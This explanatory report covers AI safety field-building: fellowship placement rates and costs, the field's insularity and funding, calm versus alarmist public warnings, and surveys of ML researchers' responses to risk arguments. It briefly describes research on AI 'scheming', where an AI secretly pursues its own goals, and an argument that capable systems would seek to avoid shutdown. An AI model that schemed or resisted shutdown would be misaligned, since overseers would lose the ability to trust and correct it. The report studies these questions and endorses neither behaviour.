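MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded an organisation. The 80% figure is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

Fewer than half of the about 157 alumni answered the 2024 survey, so the 78% represents 56 people known to be in the field. The true share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how many of those who didn't reply are also in the field. Alumni with good news were probably more likely to reply. An analysis of MATS's 2025 survey, which had the same problem, recommends treating the survey's results as an upper bound.

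Clay's count avoids this problem because he looked people up himself. He found a similar share to MATS's across the nine fellowships combined. However, he used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. One reader was very surprised that the share was so high. Clay also estimated that 4.5% of the alumni, about 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Some may be building more powerful models, while others may work in security or policy.

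What counts as working in the field also matters. In the 2024 survey, 49% of respondents had a job or internship in alignment, and 29% were researching independently, often on short grants. One wrote that independent research was "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had been applying for safety jobs for years and was starting to doubt it was worth it.

Finding a job seems even harder in the first months after a fellowship. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports on a group whom MATS had funded for extra months of research. Within five months of finishing, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but 17% had not found employment. Only 6% were at technical safety organisations, while 33% were independent researchers and 22% were doing PhDs. Many of the independent researchers and PhD students will presumably find jobs later, which would help explain why MATS's figure for older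 alumni is higher.

### Why a placement rate is not counterfactual impact

Suppose a programme trains 100 people and 80 of them are working in AI safety two years later, a placement rate of 80%. But the programme selected people who were talented and already keen, so perhaps 60 of those 80 would have entered the field without it. In that case, the programme added 20 researchers.

Even 20 may be too high an estimate of how many people the programme added to the field. If ten of them took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, it added only ten. This is quite likely when organisations have a fixed number of junior places. On the other hand, a placement rate leaves out any improvement the training made to the research of the 60 who would have joined the field anyway.

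MATS asked its alumni what would have happened without the programme, and 78% of those who had published said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. This is limited evidence, because "possibly" is a weak claim and the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. The founders' answers are more informative. Unlike Apollo's founder, the founder of Timaeus thought that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Starting a year earlier can be valuable because the field has limited time.

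A fairer test would compare fellows with similar people who just missed a place. MATS could do this with little extra work, since mentors already rank their applicants and put some on a waiting list. If 80% of the last people admitted were in the field two years later, compared with 55% of the first people on the waiting list, the programme's effect on people near the cut-off would be roughly 25 percentage points. A lottery among borderline applicants would be better still, because the two groups would differ only by chance. The results would also help donors, since a grantmaker who read Clay's post said that fellowships had been "a bit puzzling to evaluate".

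### What a recruit costs

A rough minimum for MATS comes from what it gives each fellow. Twelve weeks at $1,250 for living costs and $2,000 for computing comes to $39,000, before housing, meals, staff and the mentors' time. A hundred fellows therefore cost at least $3.9 million. In the example above, the price per recruit depends on who counts as a recruit:

| Recruits counted | Number | Minimum cost of each |
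|---|---|---|
| Everyone who completes the programme | 100 | $39,000 |
| Everyone who works in AI safety afterwards | 80 | $48,750 |
| People who would not have entered otherwise | 20 | $195,000 |
| People who also did not displace someone else | 10 | $390,000 |

The last two rows depend on invented numbers, but they show that a programme can look cheap by one measure and expensive by another. Even $390,000 might be a good price for a researcher who stays for ten years, but it would be a poor one for somebody who leaves after one year, or who needs three years of training if advanced AI arrives in two.

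BlueDot's courses look much cheaper per student. It has raised $71 million and taught 10,000 students, so it has spent at most about $7,100 on each. If 500 of them now work in the field, that comes to at most $142,000 per person working in the field. The actual figure is probably lower, since BlueDot has probably not spent all the money. But many of the 500 would have entered the field anyway or also went through a fellowship, which raises the cost of each additional researcher.

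Cutting stipends would be a mistake if the field wants experienced people, though it may be the easiest way to save money. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. But everyone surveyed had been able to accept the stipend on offer, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Someone with two children and a mortgage may have needed more than that and never applied.

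Of the same alumni, 82% rated their peers as a major part of the programme's value, and 72% said so of their mentors. This is encouraging for a field short of mentors, because a programme can bring capable beginners together much more easily than it can find another senior researcher. The least useful mentors were generally those who had little time for their fellows or little experience of mentoring.

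Prize competitions don't require mentors. CAIS's SafeBench competition offered $250,000 for new ways of measuring AI risks, split into three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Entrants can win without knowing the organiser or passing an interview, and the organiser pays only for finished work. But entrants who don't win earn nothing, so only people who can afford to work unpaid can enter.

### How the community sustains itself

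Training is only one of the things that keep people in the field. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, studied how people learn what the field's members believe and come to share their aims. They treated AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their study as an ethnography, based on observing the places where the community works.

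Ahmed and her colleagues identified four mechanisms. The first is career advice and web forums, where newcomers learn which jobs the community values and join its discussions. The second is forecasting. A prediction that AI will transform the world within five years gives a student a reason to change plans now. The third is research papers, which turn moral concerns into technical problems people can work on. The fourth is prize competitions, which pay people to answer questions the community has chosen.

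These mechanisms reinforce one another. A student might read a forecast on a forum, follow the forum's careers advice to a fellowship, write a paper during the fellowship and post it on the forum for other students to read. Ahmed and her colleagues also describe how the FTX Future Fund strengthened the community by funding organisations, research and media. The community continued after FTX collapsed.

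The study explains how ideas spread through the field, but not how many people each mechanism recruits. Many fields use the same mechanisms. Economics also has forecasts, journals, prizes and careers advice, and its students unsurprisingly come to think like economists. The mechanisms become a problem if the same few people and donors are behind all four. The study appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that a small group of industrialists constrains what computer scientists can publish. The study is therefore likely to be critical, but that doesn't make its description wrong.

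### Insularity and dependence on a few donors

Transformer's reporting describes shared offices and friendships in the field, and organisations that exchange staff with their funders. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder used to work at OpenAI, and has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. The contractor who mapped the field for MATS kept finding the same names in senior positions. One person was listed at four organisations because he had long been an important funder, and organisations often give their funders leadership or advisory roles. The contractor saw no "funny business" in this, but employees of such organisations have good reason to keep quiet if they think the funder's favourite idea is wrong.

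Critics worry most about groupthink. Transformer cites a 2025 paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. The paper compared this research with ape-language experiments from 50 years ago, in which scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into their signs. Most claims of scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. The paper called for better evidence because it treated scheming as a serious danger.

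Isolation also wastes work. Researchers in natural language processing complain that interpretability trainees rediscover published methods. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe the same risk between AI safety and AI ethics when the two camps share events but never discuss their disagreements. Because AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they had to search the websites of 35 laboratories and other groups for papers. An outsider who wants to know what the field has already tried faces a similar search.

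The field can also be hard to enter for people who already do the work. To join the Alignment Forum, the more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. A professor with twenty years of relevant publications may not want to build a new reputation by posting on a forum.

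Defenders have good answers to some of these criticisms. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time when new models appear constantly. Peer review in computer science has also become unreliable, as overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. A tight network was natural in a field that worked almost alone for a decade, and academics also hire and marry one another. Effective altruists dominate the funding partly because they took the problem seriously before others did, and without their donations MATS might not exist. Roytburg and Miller trace much of the field's direction to the movement's view that reducing existential risk is a long-term moral priority.

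These replies explain how the field became insular, but the risks remain. It is reasonable to publish before peer review for the sake of speed, but researchers should still get outside criticism afterwards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers publicly share their data and other materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders can check the work without knowing anyone in Berkeley. This would help with published research but wouldn't help applicants whom no one in the network can vouch for.

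Dependence on one donor is harder to fix. If a nonprofit gets 60% of its budget from one foundation and that foundation withdraws, the other donors have to give two and a half times as much to keep it going, and few could do so quickly. A training programme could protect itself by keeping a year's costs in reserve, but the money for that reserve would most likely come from the same foundation.

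## What counts as calm or alarmist, and what each is expected to do

Few people apply for an AI safety fellowship before something convinces them that AI could be dangerous. For some, it is a public warning, and advocates disagree about how frightening these warnings should be. The argument is hard to follow because "alarmist" can mean several things. A critic who uses the word may think the speaker has exaggerated the harm or predicted it too soon, or may just dislike the tone.

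### Five features of a warning

It helps to separate five features:

- severity: how bad the harm would be
- certainty: how likely the speaker thinks it is
- timing: how soon it could happen
- emotion: how strongly the language appeals to fear or anger
- action: whether the audience learns what it can do

Severity, certainty and timing are claims about the world that can be wrong, while emotion and action are mostly matters of presentation. A doctor who quietly tells a patient that a tumour will probably kill him within a year unless he has an operation is giving a grave message calmly.

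People often confuse severity with timing. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked other researchers when they expected superintelligence. About two-thirds answered that it was more than 25 years away, and Etzioni concluded that few of them saw AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was worried anyway. Bostrom had asked about the threat when he surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly.

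### Five well-known warnings compared

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is the open letter that came out of the Puerto Rico conference. The institute also published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains a one-sentence statement on extinction that hundreds of scientists and executives signed in May 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), MIRI's two best-known figures, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the general public. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a letter by employees of the frontier labs.

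| Warning | Severity | Certainty | Timing | Emotion | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 research letter | "Potential pitfalls" | Not stated | Not stated | None | Work on a list of research problems |
| March 2023 pause letter | Loss of control of civilisation | Possible | Labs must pause now | Strong | Labs pause for six months and governments regulate |
| May 2023 extinction statement | Extinction | A "risk" of unstated size | Not stated | None | Make the risk a global priority |
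| 2025 book | Everyone dies | Near-certain if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods | No date, but urgent | Strong | Stop anyone from building it |
| July 2026 employees' letter | AI beyond human control | A "real risk", hard to predict | Possibly close | Little | US government supports work on tools for slowing AI |

The pause letter and the book are alarmist in the sense used here, because they put catastrophe and urgency first. The pause letter has four questions in a row beginning "Should we", one of them about whether to build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but it ends with the prospect of a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the technology they already have. The 2015 letter and the employees' letter are calm.

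The extinction statement is harder to classify because it names the worst possible harm in dry language. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement's preamble said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. The press release was more dramatic, with a headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had asked only that both be priorities. Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (2023) then called the statement "terrifying" and added "Yikes".

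Journalists also changed the message of the 2026 letter. The letter requests "technical and governance tools" that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories wanted the slowdown itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more accurately described tools for use "if it ever becomes necessary". Leo Gao, a signatory from OpenAI, added a personal comment about "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", so even a calm letter can come with alarming quotations.

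Only the 2015 letter gave individual researchers work they could start the next day. A professor who agreed with the pause letter could sign it, but its demands were addressed to companies and governments. If a warning is meant to recruit researchers, this difference could matter as much as the tone.

Signature counts are a poor way to compare the tones. The institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence has about 134,000 signatures, nearly twelve times as many as the 2015 letter, but ChatGPT came out in between and made AI a subject of ordinary conversation. The signatories were different too. The 2015 letter followed a private conference of AI leaders and other experts (Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015), and all three founders of DeepMind were among the first 70 or so people to sign it (CSER, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015), so a harsher letter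 from the same people might have persuaded their colleagues just as well.

### The case for alarm

MIRI's 2024 communications strategy explains why the institute argues so bluntly for a shutdown of frontier AI development. Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager, wrote that several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and save up its credibility. She rejected the advice because many people at other organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a "watered-down version", so nobody was making the candid case in public. She also believed that audiences knew when someone was manipulating them. Most important, she thought that only "the full unvarnished message" would get governments to do something as drastic as a shutdown.

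Nate Soares, MIRI's president, applies the last argument to SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls advising its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The bill passed but was vetoed. A friend who helped write it thought the bill was slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a new industry, because people who believe everyone may die don't usually ask for annual reports. He concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

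His point about the mismatch holds for people who share his near-certainty, but somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% can ask for safety reports without seeming to hide anything.

Advocates of alarm also point to the attention it wins. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was an instant New York Times bestseller and made the best-of-2025 lists of the New Yorker and the Guardian. A blunt demand can also attract people far outside the AI safety network. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) reported on the mixture of people who supported the call to halt work on superintelligence.

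Soares's best evidence is the response to his requests for endorsements. Of about seven national security professionals, five praised the book strongly. A sixth, the retired general Jack Shanahan, called its proposals important although he doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction. But most people who worked in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. They may have had various reasons, and endorsements are weak evidence of how ordinary readers respond. Still, those who declined include the kind of experienced AI researchers that safety organisations most need. MIRI accepts this risk. It doesn't expect to convince a large majority of AI experts or think it has to.

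ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, has tried a similar approach with legislators. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meeting more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. She had been told that none would back a statement with such strong wording about extinction, but one in three did. In its 2025 impact report, ControlAI (2026) put the share at about one in two, with more than 110 supporters. ControlAI has since drafted a bill against superintelligence, which a Labour MP introduced. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

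These results show that a grave message doesn't automatically put politicians off, but not that it works better than a milder one. ControlAI didn't try a milder message on a comparable group, and the politicians had all agreed to a meeting. The briefings were also much calmer than the slogan "without mincing words" suggests. García Martínez advises advocates to smile, speak slowly and avoid jargon. She found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" invited doubt, so she instead showed politicians the 2023 extinction statement and its list of signatories, then asked them to do something specific.

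Soares makes a similar distinction. He uses "courage" to refer to what a message says, and he accepts that seeming arrogant and overconfident can cause a backlash. So the most careful defenders of alarm mainly defend plain claims about severity and certainty. They have much less reason to defend phrases like "global suicide bomb", which the British publisher used to advertise Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

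### The case for calm

If the aim is to change how AI researchers work, the calm approach has a stronger argument. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguishes extrinsic measures, such as laws and financial incentives, from intrinsic measures, which make researchers want to build safely. Extrinsic measures push researchers towards safe designs whether or not they want them. Baum thinks advocates have concentrated on these, although researchers' attitudes can decide whether such measures succeed.

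He gives two examples from outside AI. Laws that make dog owners clean up after their pets mostly work, even though officials rarely enforce them, because owners accept the reason for them. A ban on burning the American flag might lead people to burn more flags in protest. A demand that AI researchers stop their work could backfire in the same way if they saw it as an attack by outsiders.

Baum's intrinsic measures include cultivating social norms, choosing messengers whom researchers respect and framing safety so that it appeals to them. The 2015 letter did all three. Its first signatory was Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and it presented safety research as an expansion of AI research. Baum also lists stigma against harmful designs, which is harder to combine with a friendly tone. A researcher can accept that some designs are shameful if the criticism leaves an acceptable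 way to work, but a message like "your work may kill everyone" doesn't obviously leave one.

The psychological worry is that people accused of causing harm become defensive. Most researchers think of themselves as decent people doing useful work. A researcher who hears that the work is monstrous can give it up, which may be a great sacrifice, or decide that the accuser is a crank, which is much easier. Baum draws his examples from other fields, so his analysis gives a reason to expect this reaction from AI researchers but doesn't show how common it is. Ratings and interviews of researchers are a better test.

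Blame and unwelcome demands may put AI developers off more than severity does. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, which said that their technology might threaten humanity's survival. None of them is among the listed signatories of that year's pause letter, which accused labs of an "out-of-control race" and told them to stop. Amodei also signed the 2026 letter, which blames competitive pressure for the race. Willison counted 1,324 signatures from lab employees on that letter, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

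A calm tone doesn't protect a speaker from hostility. In 2015 Robert Atkinson, who ran the technology think tank ITIF, attacked the people promoting the beneficial-AI agenda and wrote of "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that thousands of AI researchers supported the agenda and that its goal was to keep AI research going. The extinction statement was dryly worded, but some critics objected to the people who had signed it. Goudarzi (2023) asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why people with such grave fears kept improving the technology, and quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract everyone from present harms.

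Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thinks that public attention makes warnings about AI more extreme. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he describes people who began with mild statements, received praise or attention, and became more alarmist. They then felt they had to stay consistent with their public position. He adds that fear can attract investors and help large companies burden their open-source competitors with regulation.

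In its open letters, the Future of Life Institute asked for research in 2015, a six-month pause in 2023 and a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. These demands seem to fit this pattern, but AI also became far more capable over those ten years, and a person who cared only about evidence might have made the same demands. The incentives Ng describes can also reward scientists for mocking the fears, since doing so can win them attention and investment. Ng admits that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, and in his own letter he calls the dangers "science fiction" without saying much about why.

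MIRI doesn't seem to publish whatever gets attention. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a member of its communications team writes that "respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not," and explains that MIRI had published disappointingly little for six months because its standards of accuracy were so high.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has made grants for AI safety, noticed that each camp thinks its sincere view also makes for better public relations. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he describes moderates who say that caution preserves good relations with universities, industry and government, and MIRI staff who say that the public is sick of caution. Both could be right about different audiences. But this belief is very convenient for each camp, which is a good reason to distrust either one's confidence about what works.

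### Routes to complacency and panic

Complacency means doing less about a danger than the evidence warrants. Panic means acting on fear so hastily that the action does little good or causes harm. Someone who loses sleep over AI and then carefully looks for useful work isn't panicking.

A warning that seems to have failed can make people complacent. In 2023, when the extinction statement had just made headlines, some people in the field worried that this would happen. Press coverage had led many readers to think catastrophe was only a few years away, although many experts thought it would take decades. The worry was that by 2028 AI might have brought large benefits and only moderate harms, making the scientists and politicians who had spoken up look silly. People might remember them as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book about economic and environmental collapse. The real danger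 might then be starting when people no longer wanted to hear about it.

Others replied that by then AI would be so impressive that nobody would laugh at people who had worried about it. They have been right about the technology so far. One OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that in four years AI had gone from first understanding language to "superhuman feats of software engineering" and breakthroughs in mathematics. But impressive products can also make people complacent. If a billion people use AI every day without obvious harm, a warning from 2023 may look mistaken even as the systems become more dangerous.

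Even an accurate warning will often look like a false alarm. Suppose a scientist correctly says that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years. Nine times out of ten, the decade will pass without one, and people will remember the scientist as wrong. Stating the probability and admitting that nobody knows the date gives some protection, though headlines often leave both out. The remedy suggested in 2023 was to say that the danger could be more than a decade away and to explain why work had to start anyway. Staying on good terms with AI ethics researchers would also help, since their warnings about present harms might look more accurate in the meantime.

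A second route is the belief that somebody else is already dealing with the problem. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company built an AI system with unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it". Calm messages may encourage this belief, because a reader who sees the heads of the leading labs call for safety research could easily conclude that the right people are already working on it.

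Helplessness has the same result. García Martínez also met the view that a society unable to remove videos of suicides from the internet had no hope of managing something as powerful as advanced AI. She answers that this is a reason to act before the technology is released, since nobody can uninvent it afterwards. That might not help a listener who thinks it is already too late, like the reader of Goudarzi's article who wrote that the barn door could not be closed after the horses had broken free. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* handles this problem better by following its extinction warning with two steps: design policies against superintelligence, then inform everyone in the democratic process and ask them to take a position.

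Alexander describes another way an extremely severe warning can lead people to do nothing. The warning would change everything if it were true, but it isn't obviously true and changing everything would be inconvenient, so people look for a reason to dismiss it. He admits to doing this with claims about falling sperm counts and abrupt climate change. Nobody has time to investigate every prediction of disaster, so everyone has to ignore most of them. More frightening language won't help much with people who dismiss warnings for these reasons, because they need to know why AI deserves attention when the other predictions don't.

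Alexander's example of the opposite mistake is the fear of overpopulation, which led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people. The disaster never came. Panic about AI might produce a badly drafted law that burdens harmless open-source projects and misses the most dangerous systems, which is close to what Ng fears. It might also make governments speed up AI development. After J. D. Vance read *AI 2027*, an interviewer asked him whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might carry on. Soares was encouraged that Vance was taking the danger seriously. But a politician who takes it seriously could still conclude that his country should build superintelligence first, if he fears a rival's more than his own country's.

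### Whether warnings inspired people to build AI

Some of the people who build the most advanced AI seem to have reasoned in a similar way. Altman put it most clearly when he wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had an obvious motive to credit his company's existence to one of its fiercest critics, and he was writing many years after the events, but as one of OpenAI's founders he would know how they made the decision.

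Records from the time support part of his account. Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, and Elon Musk both signed the 2015 research letter, and both helped found OpenAI that December. Two weeks later, Russell and Tegmark welcomed OpenAI's billion dollars as an investment in "beneficial AI research", with a large share from Musk. The billion was a hundred times the $10 million Musk had recently given for research on keeping AI beneficial. In 2015 it was reasonable to count OpenAI as a success for the safety movement.

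The evidence about DeepMind is weaker. Its founders started the company in 2010, so the 2015 letter they signed cannot have inspired them to do so, and Altman mentioned only help with funding. *Book Review*, a separate review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares admit their earlier efforts often went badly. The reviewer compares the result to a company proudly announcing that it will build the thing MIRI said would kill everyone.

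Warnings therefore quite likely helped create OpenAI. How much this sped up AI is much less clear, because Google already owned DeepMind by 2015, investment in AI was growing quickly, and another company might have built large language models a little later. A single year of acceleration could still outweigh a great deal of recruitment, because everyone working on safety would have a year less.

A calmer tone wouldn't necessarily have prevented any of this. Even when stated without emotion, the claims that AI will be extraordinarily powerful, that it may come soon and that careless people might build it first can each give a founder a reason to start a company. The 2015 letter even suggested that AI might help to end disease and poverty. Advocates who want to avoid inspiring more people to build AI would have to explain why a well-intentioned company could not control the technology either,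 which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares now argue.

### Whether a communicator may soften a belief to recruit

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees had confirmed some of what he said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A recruiter who shares those views might worry that voicing them would frighten away a good candidate or make the field sound unhinged to a professor.

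The recruiter can honestly change the emotion and the action in the message. She can leave out the exclamation marks, start with a research problem the professor would enjoy, and explain what one person could contribute. She can't honestly change the severity, certainty or timing, because these express what she believes about the danger. If she thinks extinction is likely and tells the professor that it is a remote possibility, she has misled him about the main reason for the job. Exaggerating a 2% risk to make a student feel needed would be just as bad.

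Omission is harder to judge. Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official where the boldest concern his companions would raise was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting in as little as three years. Soares calls this kind of caution cowardly. But someone who works on nuclear risks doesn't have to mention extinction in every conversation, and a job advert can't include all of an employer's beliefs. An omission becomes deceptive when the listener relies on the speaker for the whole picture, as someone deciding whether to change careers usually does.

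Candour also means stating beliefs that make a warning less frightening. MIRI's strategy includes a footnote saying that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human AI. Someone who heard only MIRI's demand to shut everything down could easily think it opposed the technology itself. Many people in the field also sincerely hold moderate views. Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%, so his cautious writing doesn't understate his concern.

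Softening a belief also has practical risks. Colleagues talk and old forum posts are easy to find, so a recruit will probably learn what the organisation's leaders think within a few weeks of arriving. Telling candidates beforehand may put off a few good ones, but hiding the belief may lose the same people after they have taken up months of a supervisor's time, when supervisors are already scarce.

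## How AI researchers respond to different arguments about risk

In 2022, about 28 AI researchers compared eight introductions to AI risk. They preferred technical ones by fellow researchers, and some disliked an emphasis on fear or extinction. This is only weak evidence for the calm approach, because the researchers rated how much they liked each introduction, and interviews from the same year suggest that even researchers who accept an argument seldom change what they work on. The evidence also predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and many researchers have since come to expect powerful AI much sooner.

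### A test of eight introductions

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) recruited readers from randomly selected authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences. Each person read or watched all eight items and scored each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it. The table gives the combined ranking.

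| Rank | Author | Subject | Stage at which people read or watched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Different ways of thinking about future AI | 2 |
| 2= | Vael Gates | What AI researchers think about AI and its risks | 6 |
| 2= | Sam Bowman | Why language researchers should engage with safety | 1 |
| 4= | John Schulman | Frequent arguments about alignment | 7 |
| 4= | Stuart Russell | Why very capable AI could be dangerous | 1 |
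| 6 | Paul Christiano | Current research on alignment | 5 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | How deep learning could produce misaligned AI | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Existential risk from power-seeking AI | 3 |

The two lowest-ranked items were probably the most direct about catastrophe. In their comments, respondents asked for experimental evidence and the views of AI researchers. Some objected to philosophy, speculation or a focus on existential risk. Gates and Burns pointed out that effective altruists tend to like the three lowest-ranked items, so the essay that convinced a recruiter may be a poor choice to send to a professor.

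Severity can't fully explain why Cotra's essay did worse than Russell's, because Russell's also describes a grave danger. People said they learned about as much from Cotra's essay as from Russell's and Schulman's, but they liked it less and agreed with it less.

The authors' reputations may have affected the responses, since their names were on the material. One reader of the results suggested repeating the test with the names swapped. But reputation doesn't explain everything, since Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, came sixth, while Gates, who isn't an AI researcher, came joint second. Gates's talk had the advantage of describing what people like the respondents thought. They probably also knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't yet paid them, though Gates said they seemed happy to criticise.

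The material took about three and a half hours, and everyone went through it in the same order. Carlsmith's talk, the least popular item, came right after Steinhardt's posts, the most popular. The contrast may have lowered the talk's ratings, and someone who heard Carlsmith's argument first might have rated everything else differently.

The order at the top could easily be due to chance. Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4. A reader calculated that if the two were equally popular, a gap at least that large would appear about 29% of the time. That calculation treated the scores as coming from two separate groups, but comparing each person's own two scores would be a better test and might give a different answer. The gap between the top and the bottom is more believable, especially because respondents gave reasons for it.

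### Whether gentler texts recruit people to the right work

Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. One reader pointed out that an article on a different subject could have won. Another guessed that most researchers would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, whereas someone who had watched Gates's talk would at least know that alignment was a real area of research.

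The main objection to choosing the most popular text is that it may recruit people to less relevant work. A computer-vision researcher who hears only that AI should be reliable might spend five years making image recognition work better in fog. That would prevent accidents and count as AI safety under a broad definition, but it wouldn't help an employer who needs somebody to detect deception in language models.

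Defenders of the gentler texts replied that a researcher who starts thinking about future AI systems may be more open to the extinction argument a few months later. The pilot can't settle this because it had no follow-up and no question about how much each item had changed participants' minds. The objection to gentler texts is strongest when a text will be a researcher's only contact with the field. If a conversation follows, the text only has to make the researcher willing to talk.

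### The 97 interviews

Conversations seemed to have some effect. In February and March 2022, before the pilot, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates recruited all but five from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were split on both. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

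Of the 55 who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so the share among all 97 interviewees was probably lower. If nobody else was interested, it was 13%.

Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to do something new at work, which could mean anything from reading a paper to starting a research project. These figures are high for a single conversation, but the researchers were replying to the person who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group.

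About 60% of those who hadn't accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had, so a lasting effect doesn't mean that someone became more worried. Those who had accepted the argument were more likely to have taken new action (about 19%, compared with 9% of those who hadn't).

Of the 13 researchers who were potentially interested in alignment research, 11 answered the follow-up question, and none of them had done anything new. All 12 researchers who had done something new had either said no to alignment research or given no answer about it. These numbers are small, but they are a good reason not to treat "I might be interested" as a sign of a future recruit.

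### Why researchers wanted concrete problems

Accepting the alignment argument made surprisingly little difference to whether researchers wanted to work on the problem. Of the 50 who gave their views on both, 37 accepted the argument. Nine of those 37 were potentially interested in working on the problem, three already worked on it, and 25 said no. Four of the 13 who didn't accept the argument were also potentially interested, though the 13 may have been unusually open-minded sceptics, since Gates tended not to press researchers who seemed frustrated.

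Their reasons were mostly practical. Those who said no had other priorities or skills, or wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems. Almost all the interested researchers said they needed to learn more, and wanted a specific research question or some incentive to work on it. Gates suspected that many researchers thought they were being asked whether they could fit an alignment project into their existing work. A doctoral student with two years left can't easily start again in a new subject, but might manage one paper that uses the methods they already know.

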